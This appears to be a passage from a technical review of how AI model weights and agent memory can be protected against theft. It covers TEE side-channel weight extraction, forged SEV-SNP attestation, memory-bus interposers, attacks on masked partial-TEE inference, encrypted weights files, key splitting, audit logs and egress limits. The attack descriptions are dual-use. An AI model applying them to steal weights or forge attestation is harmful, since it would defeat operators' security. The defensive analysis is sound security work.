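SGX lets the operating system interrupt an enclave after every instruction and see which 4 KB pages of memory it uses. Neural networks are vulnerable to this because their activation functions often run different code for different inputs. For example, one common implementation of the exponential function stops early when its input exceeds 88.72168, because the result would be too large to store. If a model multiplies the attacker's input by a hidden weight, and the early stop first occurs at an input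 of 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 / 3.2164, or about 27.58. Real neurons add several weighted inputs and a constant, so the attacker has to take several such measurements and solve a set of equations.

The team tested this on a small network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs, and recovered all 1,100 weights and 100 constants of its first layer. About 20 queries per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 gave more than five correct decimal places. An older method that works from the model's answers needs around 100 queries per parameter. The team recovered only some of the parameters in deeper layers, because an attacker can't always produce the necessary values there.

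This is strong evidence that putting a small model in an enclave doesn't guarantee that its weights stay secret. It applies less to large language models. At 20 queries per weight, extracting 70 billion parameters would take 1.4 trillion queries. A language model also accepts text rather than arbitrary numbers, and it usually runs on a GPU, where this tool for interrupting enclaves doesn't work. Intel doesn't promise that SGX hides memory access patterns, and tells developers to write sensitive code so that these patterns don't depend on secrets. Cryptographic libraries commonly follow this advice, but failure to follow it was widespread among the machine-learning libraries surveyed in the study.

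A more serious software attack appeared in May 2026. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind SEV-SNP's attestation reports on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with that feature. Each chip contains a root seed, and AMD derives a separate signing secret for every firmware version from it. In simplified form,

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ),

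where H is a one-way hash function. Firmware version v receives sᵥ. It can compute the secrets of older versions by hashing again, but it can't work backwards to those of newer versions. An attacker who breaks outdated firmware should therefore be unable to sign a report that claims to come from an updated machine.

An attacker who recovers the root seed defeats this scheme, because every other secret is derived from it. Shen and Qin found that AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that store such secrets but had not properly blocked writes. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor under old firmware, then used this flaw to recover the seed. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and a way to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. The server's remote-management chip can provide the second, so no one has to open the case.

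Shen and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD issued a security brief on the first. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan chips, where a report of fully updated firmware is no longer good evidence that the machine is safe.

A hypervisor can also attack a virtual machine through the configuration tables it supplies at start-up. These tables can contain small programs that the machine's own operating system runs, so a malicious table can read and write protected memory. According to the engineer's essay, Edgeless Systems reproduced this attack, called BadAML, on SEV-SNP. Attestation can reveal a changed table if the attestation report covers the tables and the verifier knows the correct values, but the engineer criticises Google Cloud for not publishing signed values.

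### Whether physical access should count

The chip makers don't dispute the interposer results. Intel says it excluded such attacks in a 2021 paper, and that its server memory encryption has no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. It didn't plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the later attack doesn't change the company's position. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

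Asad and colleagues give the most developed argument for this position. They say the 2025 attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical access. The same cloud company usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, but a customer can trust it to secure the building without trusting it to run the hypervisor, because the two are not equally easy to attack. A stolen administrator password gives an intruder control of many hypervisors from another country, while an interposer requires someone to enter a guarded building and open a particular server.

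The researchers answer that people use these products in places where nobody guards the server. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own hardware if it passes attestation. Daniel Genkin, a member of the TEE.fail team, told Goodin that a remote user can't check whether a server is in a reputable data centre or an attacker's basement. Researchers at KU Leuven add that maintenance staff and government agencies may have access even to a well-guarded site. Goodin also found that NVIDIA and several of the chip makers' customers, including Anthropic, claim protection against physical attacks that the chip makers exclude.

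The vendors' exclusion is reasonable for direct theft from memory when a company runs its model in a well-guarded data centre. It is less convincing for attestation. The vendors assume that each chip is in trustworthy hands, but an ordinary attestation report shows only that a chip is genuine, not who has it. An attacker can therefore forge a report using a key taken from any badly guarded server.

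### Proposed repairs and their costs

Randomised encryption would hide the repeats. The processor would mix a fresh number into every write, so that storing "no" twice gave two unrelated ciphertexts. It would have to keep each number to decrypt the data later, which takes space and adds memory traffic. Early versions of SGX for personal computers worked this way, but protected no more than 256 MB according to Goodin, or 512 MB according to Chuang and colleagues. Intel gave up the stronger method when it extended protection to up to 1 TB on servers.

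Chuang and colleagues report that, in Intel's view, updating microcode (a processor's low-level instructions) can't change the memory encryption on existing chips. Servers already in use will therefore keep the weakness. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would involve "significant trade-offs" in the total cost of ownership, but gave no figure.

Programmers can already protect selected data. TEE.fail suggests placing a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, beside every 64 bits of sensitive data. The counter changes with each write, so the 128-bit block never repeats. This doubles the memory required, which hardly matters for a few keys but would expand 140 GB of weights to 280 GB. Weights also rarely change and are hard to guess, so they have little need for this protection.

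An integrity tree protects against altered and outdated data. Each block of memory gets a counter, which increases whenever the processor writes the block, and a tag that depends on the data and the counter. A second level of counters protects groups of these counters, a third protects groups of the second, and so on up to a single value inside the processor. If an attacker puts back an old block with its old tag and counter, the restored values no longer match the level above. The attacker can replace the higher levels too, but not the value inside the processor.

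The tree grows with the memory it protects. With eight members per group and 64-byte blocks, it needs 8 levels for 256 MB of memory and 12 for 1 TB. A read may require the processor to fetch and check several of these levels, unless they are still in its cache. This would badly slow a language model that reads all its weights for every token. But since the weights don't change during use, a design could give them all one version number and avoid most of the tree. Tags alone would not stop WireTap or TEE.fail, because those attacks only read data. The encryption would also have to use the counters, which would make it randomised.

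Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models have a cryptographic integrity mode, which Intel says provides additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The mode doesn't hide repeated ciphertext, so an attacker who only records traffic can still compare values.

Proof of location takes a different approach. It leaves the encryption as it is and tries to establish that a server is somewhere an attacker can't easily reach. The simplest version is a list of approved chips. A company that owns its servers can record their identities when it installs them and refuse all others, at very little cost. A company that rents servers needs the cloud provider to vouch for them, and providers differ:

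- Google Cloud signs its firmware, but its TDX and SEV-SNP reports have no Google signature showing that the machine is in Google's buildings. The essay's author notes that anyone could run the published firmware at home and obtain a similar report.
- Microsoft's Azure does vouch that a machine is in its cloud. In return, customers must trust a layer of Microsoft software that they can't match to its published source code.

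Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity and invalidates old endorsements, so anyone who checks for a current endorsement would reject a stolen key. According to the essay, the tools for using the standard had not yet been released.

The main drawback of these methods is that users must again rely on the operator, a reliance confidential computing was meant to reduce. A signature can't rule out a dishonest technician or a government order to the provider. Open networks also stop being open. After WireTap, Secret Network restricted itself to an approved list of machines and stopped accepting new ones.

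### Which attackers encryption still stops

WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all need a running server whose processor is still using the key, and the attack by Spielman and colleagues needs an enclave that answers queries. None of them decrypts a single copy of encrypted memory taken away for study, so a thief who leaves with chilled memory modules still gets only ciphertext. AMD made the same distinction when it told Goodin that SEV-SNP can mitigate offline attacks such as cold-boot analysis but that interposers on a running machine are out of scope.

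On a server with SEV-SNP or TDX, the hypervisor intruder in the hypothetical case is in nearly the same position. On AMD servers without ciphertext hiding, repeated snapshots could expose some small secrets, but not the weights. To get further, the intruder has to interfere with the running system, for example through a malicious start-up table, which gives the operator at least a chance to notice.

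Memory encryption is much weaker against someone who can work on a server while it is running, such as a technician with an interposer and control of the operating system. It also doesn't help when an attacker uses a forged attestation report to get the weights' decryption key from a key release service, because the attacker can then decrypt a stolen weights file without attacking the memory of the server that runs the model.

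## The case for splitting state and keys between separate systems

To run a model from an encrypted weights file, a thief needs both the file and its key. An operator can keep the two on separate systems, so that the S captured in a snapshot of either one lacks something the model needs to run.

Splitting state and keys between separate systems is meant to make an attacker break into two systems instead of one, so neither has to be unbreakable. Critics can object that the two have to come together whenever the model runs, and that systems that look separate often share an administrator, a supplier or a password.

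### Encrypted weights and a key release service

In *CryptoTensors*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) build the separation into the weights file. They extend Safetensors, a widely used file format for language models. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (here, a matrix of weights), and the weights follow. CryptoTensors encrypts the weights but leaves the header readable, so existing software can still find and load individual tensors.

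Each tensor has its own random key. A master key encrypts all of these keys, and the encrypted keys go into the header. Only the master key has to be stored elsewhere, for instance in a key release service. Loading a model then takes four steps:

1. The loading program checks a digital signature on the header, which would reveal any change to the file's access rules.
2. It checks whether the machine meets the local rules, such as being an approved device.
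3. It sends the header and measurements of the machine to the key release service, which checks the signature again and applies its own rules.
4. If the machine passes, the service returns the master key, and the program decrypts the tensors.

The check in step 2 is an in-memory defence, so an attacker who controls the machine can remove it. Removing it doesn't help them, because the check in step 3 runs on another system, which still has the master key.

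A copy of the disk or of a backup now contains only ciphertext. This protects the original weights file, which CloakLM and moving-target transformations leave exposed. In tests on six Qwen3 models served with vLLM, encrypted files took between 6 and 20 times as long to load. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took 112 seconds instead of 8. After loading, the models generated tokens at speeds within 3% of normal.

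Most of the extra loading time came from copying data between buffers, so better code could remove much of the delay. For a tensor of about 300 MB, decryption accounted for only 0.055 of 0.41 seconds. At that rate, decrypting 140 GB would take about 25 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the key release service is trustworthy, exclude it from their threat model, and leave the details of how their format would work with it to future work. Their results are good evidence that encrypted weights files are practical, but they don't show how well the service would resist an attack. The service is an attractive target because one readable snapshot of it could contain the keys to every model it serves.

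### Dividing a key among several holders

An operator can avoid keeping a whole key in one place by splitting it into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the key is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, so that numbers wrap round to 0 after 16. The operator picks a random slope, say 7, and gives holder number x the share

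share(x) = 5 + 7x (mod 17).

The three shares are 12, 2 and 9. Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the slope, since 2 − 12 = −10, which equals 7 modulo 17. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the key, 12 − 7 = 5. Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 17 possible keys fits a share of 12 with exactly one slope. A real system works the same way with a prime larger than any possible key.

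An attacker might copy one holder's share in January and another's in June. The holders can make that pair useless by regularly refreshing their shares, adding points from a new random line that passes through zero. With a slope of 4, they add 4, 8 and 12, which gives new shares of 16, 10 and 4. Any two new shares still produce 5, but an attacker who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 14. The holders must also delete the old shares from their backups, or an attacker could still collect two from the same period.

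Changing the shares works, unlike changing the weights, because no single holder ever has a complete, working set. But some machine has to combine two shares. If the inference server does this, a snapshot of its memory taken at that moment contains the key. A separate machine could combine them instead, but it would be as attractive a target as the undivided key release service.

### After the server has the key

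Running a model requires full access to its weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain. Once a key release service has sent the key, the running machine holds the key, the plaintext weights or both. CryptoTensors decrypts each tensor when a program first uses it and then keeps the plaintext in memory. An ordinary language model uses nearly all its tensors to produce the first token, so decrypting on demand protects them only briefly.

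The server may erase the master key after loading, which would protect any other files encrypted with it, but the weights stay in memory. A server that takes two minutes to load its model and restarts once a week has the complete plaintext weights in memory for 99.98% of the week.

| State of the server | What a snapshot contains without memory encryption | What it contains with memory encryption |
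|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Encrypted weights file | Encrypted weights file |
| Loading the model | Encrypted file, key and some plaintext weights | Ciphertext from main memory |
| Answering requests | Encrypted file and all the plaintext weights | Ciphertext from main memory; weights in GPU memory depend on access control |

Splitting state and keys doesn't protect the copy of the weights held in memory while the model is in use, so an operator also needs memory encryption. Memory encryption alone is not enough either, because an intruder might find the weights file's key on the disk or in a backup.

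### Removing a small part of the model

Another approach removes a small but essential part of each weight matrix and leaves the rest readable. In *LoREnc*, Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) designed such a scheme for phones and similar devices. They argue that encrypting a whole model doesn't suit these devices, because running it would require loading the plaintext model into memory.

LoREnc uses singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix W into two parts:

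W = W̃ + L,

where L contains the few strongest patterns in the matrix, four in most of the experiments, and W̃ is the remainder. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, L takes 32,768 numbers to store, about 0.2% of the total. The device stores W̃ openly. The developer merges L into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a particular task, then removes part of the adapter to serve as a restoration key. A TEE protects this key. An authorised device adds all the pieces together as the model runs and gets exactly the adapted model. It never has the original W by itself.

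Without the restoration key, the models produced nonsense. The protected GPT-2 answered a test prompt by repeating the same letter and quotation mark. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, the average CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Authorised users got the original results apart from tiny rounding errors. The scheme added 0.2% to the running time on a smartphone, but memory was limited, so the team could time only the middle section of the image model.

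A thief can try to restore the missing part by further training. After one pass through 100,000 training examples, the protected model's CLIP score rose to 0.231, about three-quarters of the way back to the original. Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original performance. LoREnc certainly resists retraining better than NNSplitter, an earlier scheme whose protected model regained its full score after 1,000 examples. But LoREnc's score was still rising at the largest amount of data tested, and a well-funded thief could use much more. A thief who knows the method also knows that each missing part has only four patterns, so they could train only a correction of that size.

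The LoREnc team says it aims for practical resistance to known recovery methods, not cryptographic security. LoREnc is also subject to the timing limit because the device needs the restoration key for every calculation. A snapshot of the running device would therefore include the key unless the TEE itself performs the restoration step.

### Partial shielding and reused masks

Partial shielding splits both the model and the calculation between a TEE and a GPU outside it. The GPU stores the weights in a disguised form and does the heavy multiplication, while the TEE holds the secrets needed to use the results. TransLinkGuard disguises the weights by rearranging them in a secret order. The TEE must then rearrange the model's intermediate values to match, without revealing the order to whoever controls the GPU.

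It hides the order with masks. If a is a row of intermediate values and W a weight matrix, the TEE adds a random mask m and sends the sum to the GPU. Leaving out the rearrangement, the GPU calculates

(a + m)W = aW + mW,

and the TEE subtracts mW to get the true result. To do this, the TEE has to know mW. Working it out for a fresh mask requires the same large multiplication that the GPU was supposed to take over.

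The usual shortcut is to prepare a small number of masks and their products when the system starts, then mix them in new random proportions for each calculation. In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that this shortcut destroys the protection. With ten prepared masks, every mixture is confined to ten dimensions, while the rows it should hide have 14,336 dimensions in Llama 3 8B.

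As a smaller example, suppose the TEE must hide two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and every mask is a multiple of (1, 2). It sends a₁ + t and a₂ + 2t, with a new random t each time. Twice the first sent value minus the second always equals 2a₁ − a₂, so the attacker learns that combination without knowing t. With ten masks and 14,336 numbers, 14,326 independent combinations are unaffected by the masks.

The attacker in the study controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system and the GPU, and can choose inputs. The TEE itself works perfectly. The attack recovered the secret order of one layer at a time:

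| Model | Queries per layer | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At these speeds, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours, and the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model about 34 hours. The rebuilt 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the shielded version.

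Preparing more masks only lengthened the attack in proportion, and choosing a random subset each time only increased the number of queries needed. With enough queries, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. A related attack defeated the integrity checks in two other designs, Soter and TSQP, which mix test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work to detect tampering. Because the test inputs also come from a small prepared set, an attacker can recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the rest.

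The mathematical argument is strong, but the team tested it on their own simulations of the published designs. They also applied it to a version of TransLinkGuard with prepared masks, which they argue any such system would need for a large language model. In their tests, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.6 seconds with prepared ones. Those tests used single-threaded code in an SGX enclave, so a newer TEE with more cores would probably reduce the gap.

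A TEE could also prepare a large stock of masks and use each only once. By the paper's figures, a mask and its product take about 74 KB per layer for Llama 3 8B, or 2.4 MB per token across all layers. A stock for 10,000 tokens would need about 24 GB, and the TEE would still have to do every multiplication in advance.

This attack needs a live system that responds to queries, so a single cold snapshot isn't enough. Other attacks may need much less. Saini and colleagues describe earlier work that compares disguised weights with a known public model to infer the hidden parts. Rearranging a matrix changes the position of its weights but not their values, so fine-tuned weights may still be close enough to the originals to match. A snapshot of GPU memory could supply the disguised weights. The method works only on models adapted from public ones, so a laboratory's own model would be harder to attack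 this way.

### Layered memory for agents

An agent's stored notes and past conversations can be as sensitive as the weights. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey of confidential computing for agents, counts them among the most valuable targets in such systems. It also concludes that protection for long-term agent memory is much less mature than protection for a model answering individual requests.

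*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, proposes signing each stored item and recording the agent's actions in a hash chain, similar to Memoir's history of requests. These measures would reveal a forged or altered memory, but they wouldn't stop a thief from reading a copied one. Permission rules that decide which user or agent may read an item have the same limit, because someone reading a copy of the store can bypass the program that enforces them.

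*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) combines layered memory with encryption and lists memory dumps and cold-boot attacks among the threats. It divides an agent's memory system into five layers by function: storage, extracting facts from new data, learning from them, retrieval, and access control. All five run inside a TEE. Frequently used data stays in the TEE's encrypted memory, while the rest is kept encrypted on ordinary disks until a query needs it.

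Each document, conversation or fact has its own key. To delete an item, the system destroys its key instead of trying to erase every copy of the data. If an agent writes a file on Tuesday and deletes it on Wednesday, a thief who copied the disk on Tuesday has only ciphertext and, after the deletion, can no longer steal the key needed to read it.

MemTrust also makes it harder to learn anything by comparing copies from different dates. When it forgets some items, it re-encrypts the whole database, so every part changes and the forgotten items don't stand out. This takes about 12% of processor time in the background. During retrieval, it also fetches decoy data so that an observer can't easily tell which stored items a user's question concerned, though one decoy per query doubles the work.

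The team built a prototype on AMD processors and reports a total overhead of less than 20%. Attestation adds 150 to 250 milliseconds to opening a new connection, but not to later requests on the same connection. The paper mentions penetration testing in its introduction but gives no results from it in the security analysis.

MemTrust is closer to a detailed form of memory encryption than to a split between systems. Its layers have different jobs and many keys, but they all run in one confidential virtual machine. The most important keys sit at a higher privilege level than the Python code that handles users' data, which should help if someone breaks into that code, but both levels depend on the same processor. The prototype runs on an AMD Zen 5 processor, the generation on which the TEE.fail team extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine.

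Zhou and colleagues also let users keep the master key on their own systems. This is a real separation, because a copy of the cloud provider's disks does not include the key. But while the agent is working, the keys it needs are inside the virtual machine, so the timing limit applies again.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption is an exception to the timing limit because the server never decrypts the weights. A simple scheme hides each number by adding a secret number to it. The owner turns 3 into 43 by adding 40, and 4 into 29 by adding 25. The server adds 43 and 29 to get 72, and the owner subtracts both secret numbers to get 7. The server has done the addition without access to 3, 4 or 7. Practical schemes use much more complicated mathematics so that the server can multiply as well as add.

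If a server ran a whole model this way, a snapshot taken at any moment would contain only encrypted weights and encrypted answers.

The main obstacle is speed. Zhu and colleagues, citing 2024 work by de Castro, Polychroniadou and Escudero, report that a model with about 100 million parameters needs several minutes for each pass, even with a GPU. A language model needs roughly one pass per token, so if time grew in proportion to size, a 70-billion-parameter model, 700 times as large, would need a day or more for each token. Newer methods may be considerably faster, but even a millionfold improvement would yield only about ten tokens per second. Steps other than simple addition and multiplication, such as turning scores into probabilities, are especially difficult.

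Secure multi-party computation takes the idea of splitting further by dividing the weights themselves. The owner picks a random matrix W₁ and calculates W₂ = W − W₁. One server gets W₁ and the other W₂, and with suitable arithmetic each part looks completely random. For an input x,

W₁x + W₂x = Wx,

so the two servers can multiply by W although neither has it. A snapshot of one server contains no useful information about the weights, even while the model is running.

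The servers can do the multiplications separately and add up the results, but they can't do this for the functions a language model applies between multiplications. If one server collected the results to apply these functions itself, it would have access to the model's intermediate values and could eventually work out the weights. The servers must instead exchange many messages at every layer, which Zhu and colleagues think requires too much communication and computation for large language models. The method also fails if one intruder can copy both servers.

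### What has to be independent

Splitting state and keys between two systems reduces risk only if breaking into one doesn't give an attacker access to the other. Systems with different names, addresses and passwords can still share something that lets an attacker into both.

| What the systems share | How an attacker could get both parts |
|---|---|
| Administrators | Bribe, threaten or deceive one person who can copy the weights and approve key releases |
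| Credentials | Find the key release service's password on the inference server's disk |
| Hypervisor | Use one management console to take snapshots of both virtual machines |
| Backups | Copy both systems from the same backup store |
| Hardware supplier | Exploit one processor flaw on both systems |
| Attestation root | Use one stolen signing key to pass every check |

The BRICKSTORM intrusions show that a shared hypervisor is a realistic concern. If a company ran its key release service as a virtual machine under the same console as its inference server, an attacker with one administrator's password could copy both.

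A simple calculation shows how much a shared account matters. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaching each of two systems in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. Now suppose that both systems also accept one administrator's account, which has a 2% chance of being stolen. The chance that the attacker gets into both becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.022,

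about nine times as high. Halving the chance of breaching each system separately would reduce this only to about 0.021. Halving the risk to the shared account would reduce it to about 0.012, so the operator should start there.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities for AI companies. They also assume that the shared account is the only connection between the breaches. In practice, an attacker skilled enough to break into one system is more likely to succeed at the other. Suppose the two systems share nothing, and the company faces a very capable attacker in one year out of ten. In that year each system has a 40% chance of being breached, and in other years the chance is 1.1%. The average for each system is still about 5%, but the chance of losing both is about 1.6%, more than six times what it would be if the breaches were independent.

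The same calculation helps an operator choose how to divide a key. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of a breach, an attacker has a 0.25% chance of getting both halves of a key split in two. With three holders and any two shares sufficient, the chance rises to about 0.7%, but the operator is much less likely to lose access to the key. If each holder also has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the operator can't use the two-part key 9.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the three-part key. If one administrator's account opens any two of the three holders, the chance of theft rises to about 2.7%.

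Independent systems are more expensive because they need two teams, two suppliers and two sets of backups. The operator also has to maintain both properly, or the second may become the easier target. Complete independence may not be possible for attestation, because only a few companies make suitable processors.

Cloud platforms can also combine roles that customers expect to be separate. Zhou and colleagues point out that on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own isolation technology, Amazon's hypervisor signs the attestation reports. Google's Confidential Space simplifies attestation but makes the customer depend on Google's identity service. In both cases, the customer wants protection from the provider's administrators, yet the provider helps decide which machines pass attestation.

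### What a forged attestation report does to key release

A key release service normally relies on a signed report from the machine requesting a key, without inspecting the machine directly. The request also includes a public key for encrypting the reply. An attacker who can sign false reports can claim to be running the approved loading program on an up-to-date processor and supply their own public key. The service then encrypts the weights key so that the attacker can read it. This attack works even if the service runs correctly and its memory is perfectly protected.

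TEE.fail and the attack by Shen and Qin both produced secrets that an attacker can use to sign such reports. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights file, and how hard that is to get depends on the operator. Zhu and colleagues say that a company can safely distribute a CryptoTensors file through a public model hub, since the file is useless without the master key. Anyone can get a file published this way, so an attacker might need only a forged report.

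Dividing the key doesn't solve this problem if every holder applies the same test, because the attacker can send one forged report to all three and collect every share. The holders need to check different things. One might accept an attestation report, another might accept only chips that the operator recorded at installation, and a third might require an employee's approval. A forged report would then obtain only one share, which reveals nothing about the key. A genuine server that passed the first two checks could still restart at night without waiting for the employee.

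## Detecting a copy from outside the machine and slowing its removal

Encrypting memory and splitting keys limit what a thief can do with a snapshot, but they don't stop anyone from taking one. Some defences therefore assume that copying will sometimes succeed, and try to detect it from outside the machine and slow the transfer of the data out.

A monitor inside the server can't observe a read from beneath it, but the intruder has to use other equipment that may keep records. In the hypothetical case of the rented server, the intruder logged in to the hypervisor's management console, ordered a snapshot and wrote at least 140 GB to storage. Another system could have logged each step. But someone with enough access to take the copy can often switch off the log as well.

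### Places where a copy leaves a trace

| Safeguard | Snapshot routes it covers | Who could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor audit log | Hypervisor snapshots | Hypervisor administrators |
| Storage and backup logs | Stolen backups, and other snapshots written to shared storage | Storage and backup administrators |
| Checkpoint permissions and logs | Process checkpoints ordered through a container platform | Platform administrators, or anyone with full control of the host |
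| Chassis and rack sensors | Physical theft of memory or disks | Maintenance and security staff |
| Rules on staff access | Physical theft, and snapshots ordered by a single insider | Managers, or several employees acting together |

An audit log is of little use if the intruder can edit it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting model weights. The report recommends recording all sensitive interactions with the weights in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Against state-backed attackers, it recommends enforcing this in hardware, for example with a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. The hypervisor could then send entries to a separate network, but an intruder couldn't use the link to erase them.

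An administrator might still turn off logging before ordering the snapshot, so the people who receive the log should treat a sudden stop in entries as an alarm. They also need to be different people from the hypervisor's administrators, or an attacker with one stolen account could both turn off the logging and dismiss the alarm.

Routine maintenance and backups also produce snapshots, so a log entry alone doesn't reveal a theft. If an operator never took memory snapshots of inference servers, any that appeared in the log would be suspicious. These servers need snapshots less than a training job does, because after a failure they can reload their weights from the original file, while a training job might lose hours of progress. RAND similarly recommends that, to counter attackers at this level, staff investigate any communication that doesn't fit a small set of known patterns, though it acknowledges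 that this may not be feasible for all of an organisation's systems.

Copying could take only a few minutes, so even a prompt alert may come too late to prevent it. An employee who reads the alert the next morning can replace any passwords and keys that were in memory, but can't make the copied weights unreadable. If the copy is still stored inside the data centre, however, the employee may be able to stop it from leaving.

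On Kubernetes, an operator can restrict who may checkpoint a container and log every request. The restriction stops ordinary users of the platform, but an intruder with full control of the host can run the checkpoint tool CRIU directly, without going through Kubernetes or its log.

Detecting physical theft requires different sensors, such as a switch that registers when someone opens a server's case or a sensor on the rack door. These would help detect someone removing chilled memory modules or installing an interposer, but not a hypervisor snapshot. They also produce an alert whenever a technician replaces a faulty part. The operator has to compare alerts with work orders, which may miss a dishonest technician who has a genuine work order.

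RAND also recommends searching for unauthorised devices, for example monthly. Against the strongest attackers, it suggests inspecting hardware about once a week for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. Since a TEE.fail attack may take only minutes, an attacker could install and remove an interposer between inspections. Continuous sensors and a rule that nobody may approach the machines alone are better suited to this threat.

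Staff rules can also limit remote copying. To protect against insiders, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to copy the weights and would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. A hypervisor snapshot of a server with readable memory also copies the full weights, so under a strict reading, every administrator who can order one would count towards the limit. On a rented server, some of these administrators work for the cloud provider.

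Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, perhaps a few dozen at most. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces could ease the conflict by letting researchers work with a model without being able to read its weights.

Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. That figure excludes thieves who were never caught, so it may overstate how often colleagues notice.

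A honeypot is a decoy that raises an alarm when someone uses it. RAND gives the example of a fake weights file on a poorly protected server, but notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. A fake file does little against a cold snapshot, because a thief who opens it on their own equipment triggers no alarm. A fake password might work better, because the thief can test it only on the operator's systems.

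### How an egress limit slows a theft

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. It takes advantage of the size of a model's weights. The number of days needed to remove them is

days = size / (compression × daily limit).

At 1 GB a day, removing 140 GB takes 140 days. Compressing the weights sixteen-fold first reduces them to 8.75 GB, which takes less than nine days. Brown and colleagues achieved about this much compression only on a much smaller model, so a thief might not manage it with this one.

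The delay helps only if someone discovers the theft in time. Suppose the operator has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day. A thief who needs 140 days has a 24% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 92% for one who needs 8.75 days. Better audit logs and a lower limit therefore work well together, since the logs raise the daily chance of discovery and the limit gives the operator more days to notice.

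RAND advises operators to set the limit on the assumption that a thief will compress the model to 4 bits per weight, which would reduce the 140 GB model to 35 GB. It also advises adding a large safety margin, because part of a model may be dangerous on its own and thieves may find better methods. Overall, RAND suggests treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is in memory, which here means 14 GB at most. The sixteen-fold compressed file would be even smaller.

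Against state-backed attackers, RAND suggests limiting all outgoing network traffic from the protected area to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year. For 140 GB of weights, this is 7 GB a year, or about 19 MB a day. At that rate, removing the full weights would take 20 years, and removing the compressed file would take 15 months. If the operator set the limit at 5% of 14 GB instead, removing the compressed file would take 12.5 years.

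Such a low limit may be impractical for a public service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centres running models often handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a day. Someone who reads ten pages of text a day receives about 30 KB, so a limit of 1 GB would be enough for around 33,000 such users, but 19 MB for only about 640. Images would use up the limit much sooner.

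The limit has to cover all the servers together. If each server had its own limit, a thief with access to many servers could take a different part of the model from each. At 19 MB a day from each of 100 servers, the compressed file would be out in less than five days.

Experts who spoke to RAND were sharply divided on output limits. Some called them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right probably depends on the system. Under the 5% rule, a server running a 3.6 TB model could send out about 490 MB a day, enough for about 16,000 readers. A research or backup server has no public users, so its limit could be much lower. A popular service running a small model is the hardest case, because its normal answers may soon add up to more data than the model itself.

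Egress limits also do little to protect small secrets. An attacker can send out a decryption key almost instantly. Conversations are easy to send out too, because the text of a 128K-token request is only about half a megabyte, far smaller than its key-value cache.

### Ways around the limit

An egress limit counts only the data that crosses the network links it controls, so it doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk. A pocket-sized disk can hold 140 GB. Only physical measures, such as searches, locked racks and bans on personal devices, guard against this.

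The limit also fails if the attacker controls the network equipment that enforces it. A network administrator, or an intruder with that person's password, might raise the limit or send the traffic by another path. RAND suggests low-bandwidth cables, so that raising the limit would require replacing a cable. This helps against a remote intruder but not against the staff who install the cables.

A thief may also find a copy that the operator has already sent outside. Many companies keep backups at a second site, and a system that copies full weights files there needs an exemption from any strict limit on outbound data. A thief who controls the network or storage at the second site can take the files without sending anything out of the first.

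Rinberg and colleagues list stolen backups among the ways an attacker could obtain a model. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise thorough protection. Servers that store backups of the weights or hold the decryption keys therefore need the same guards, logs and limits as the inference server.

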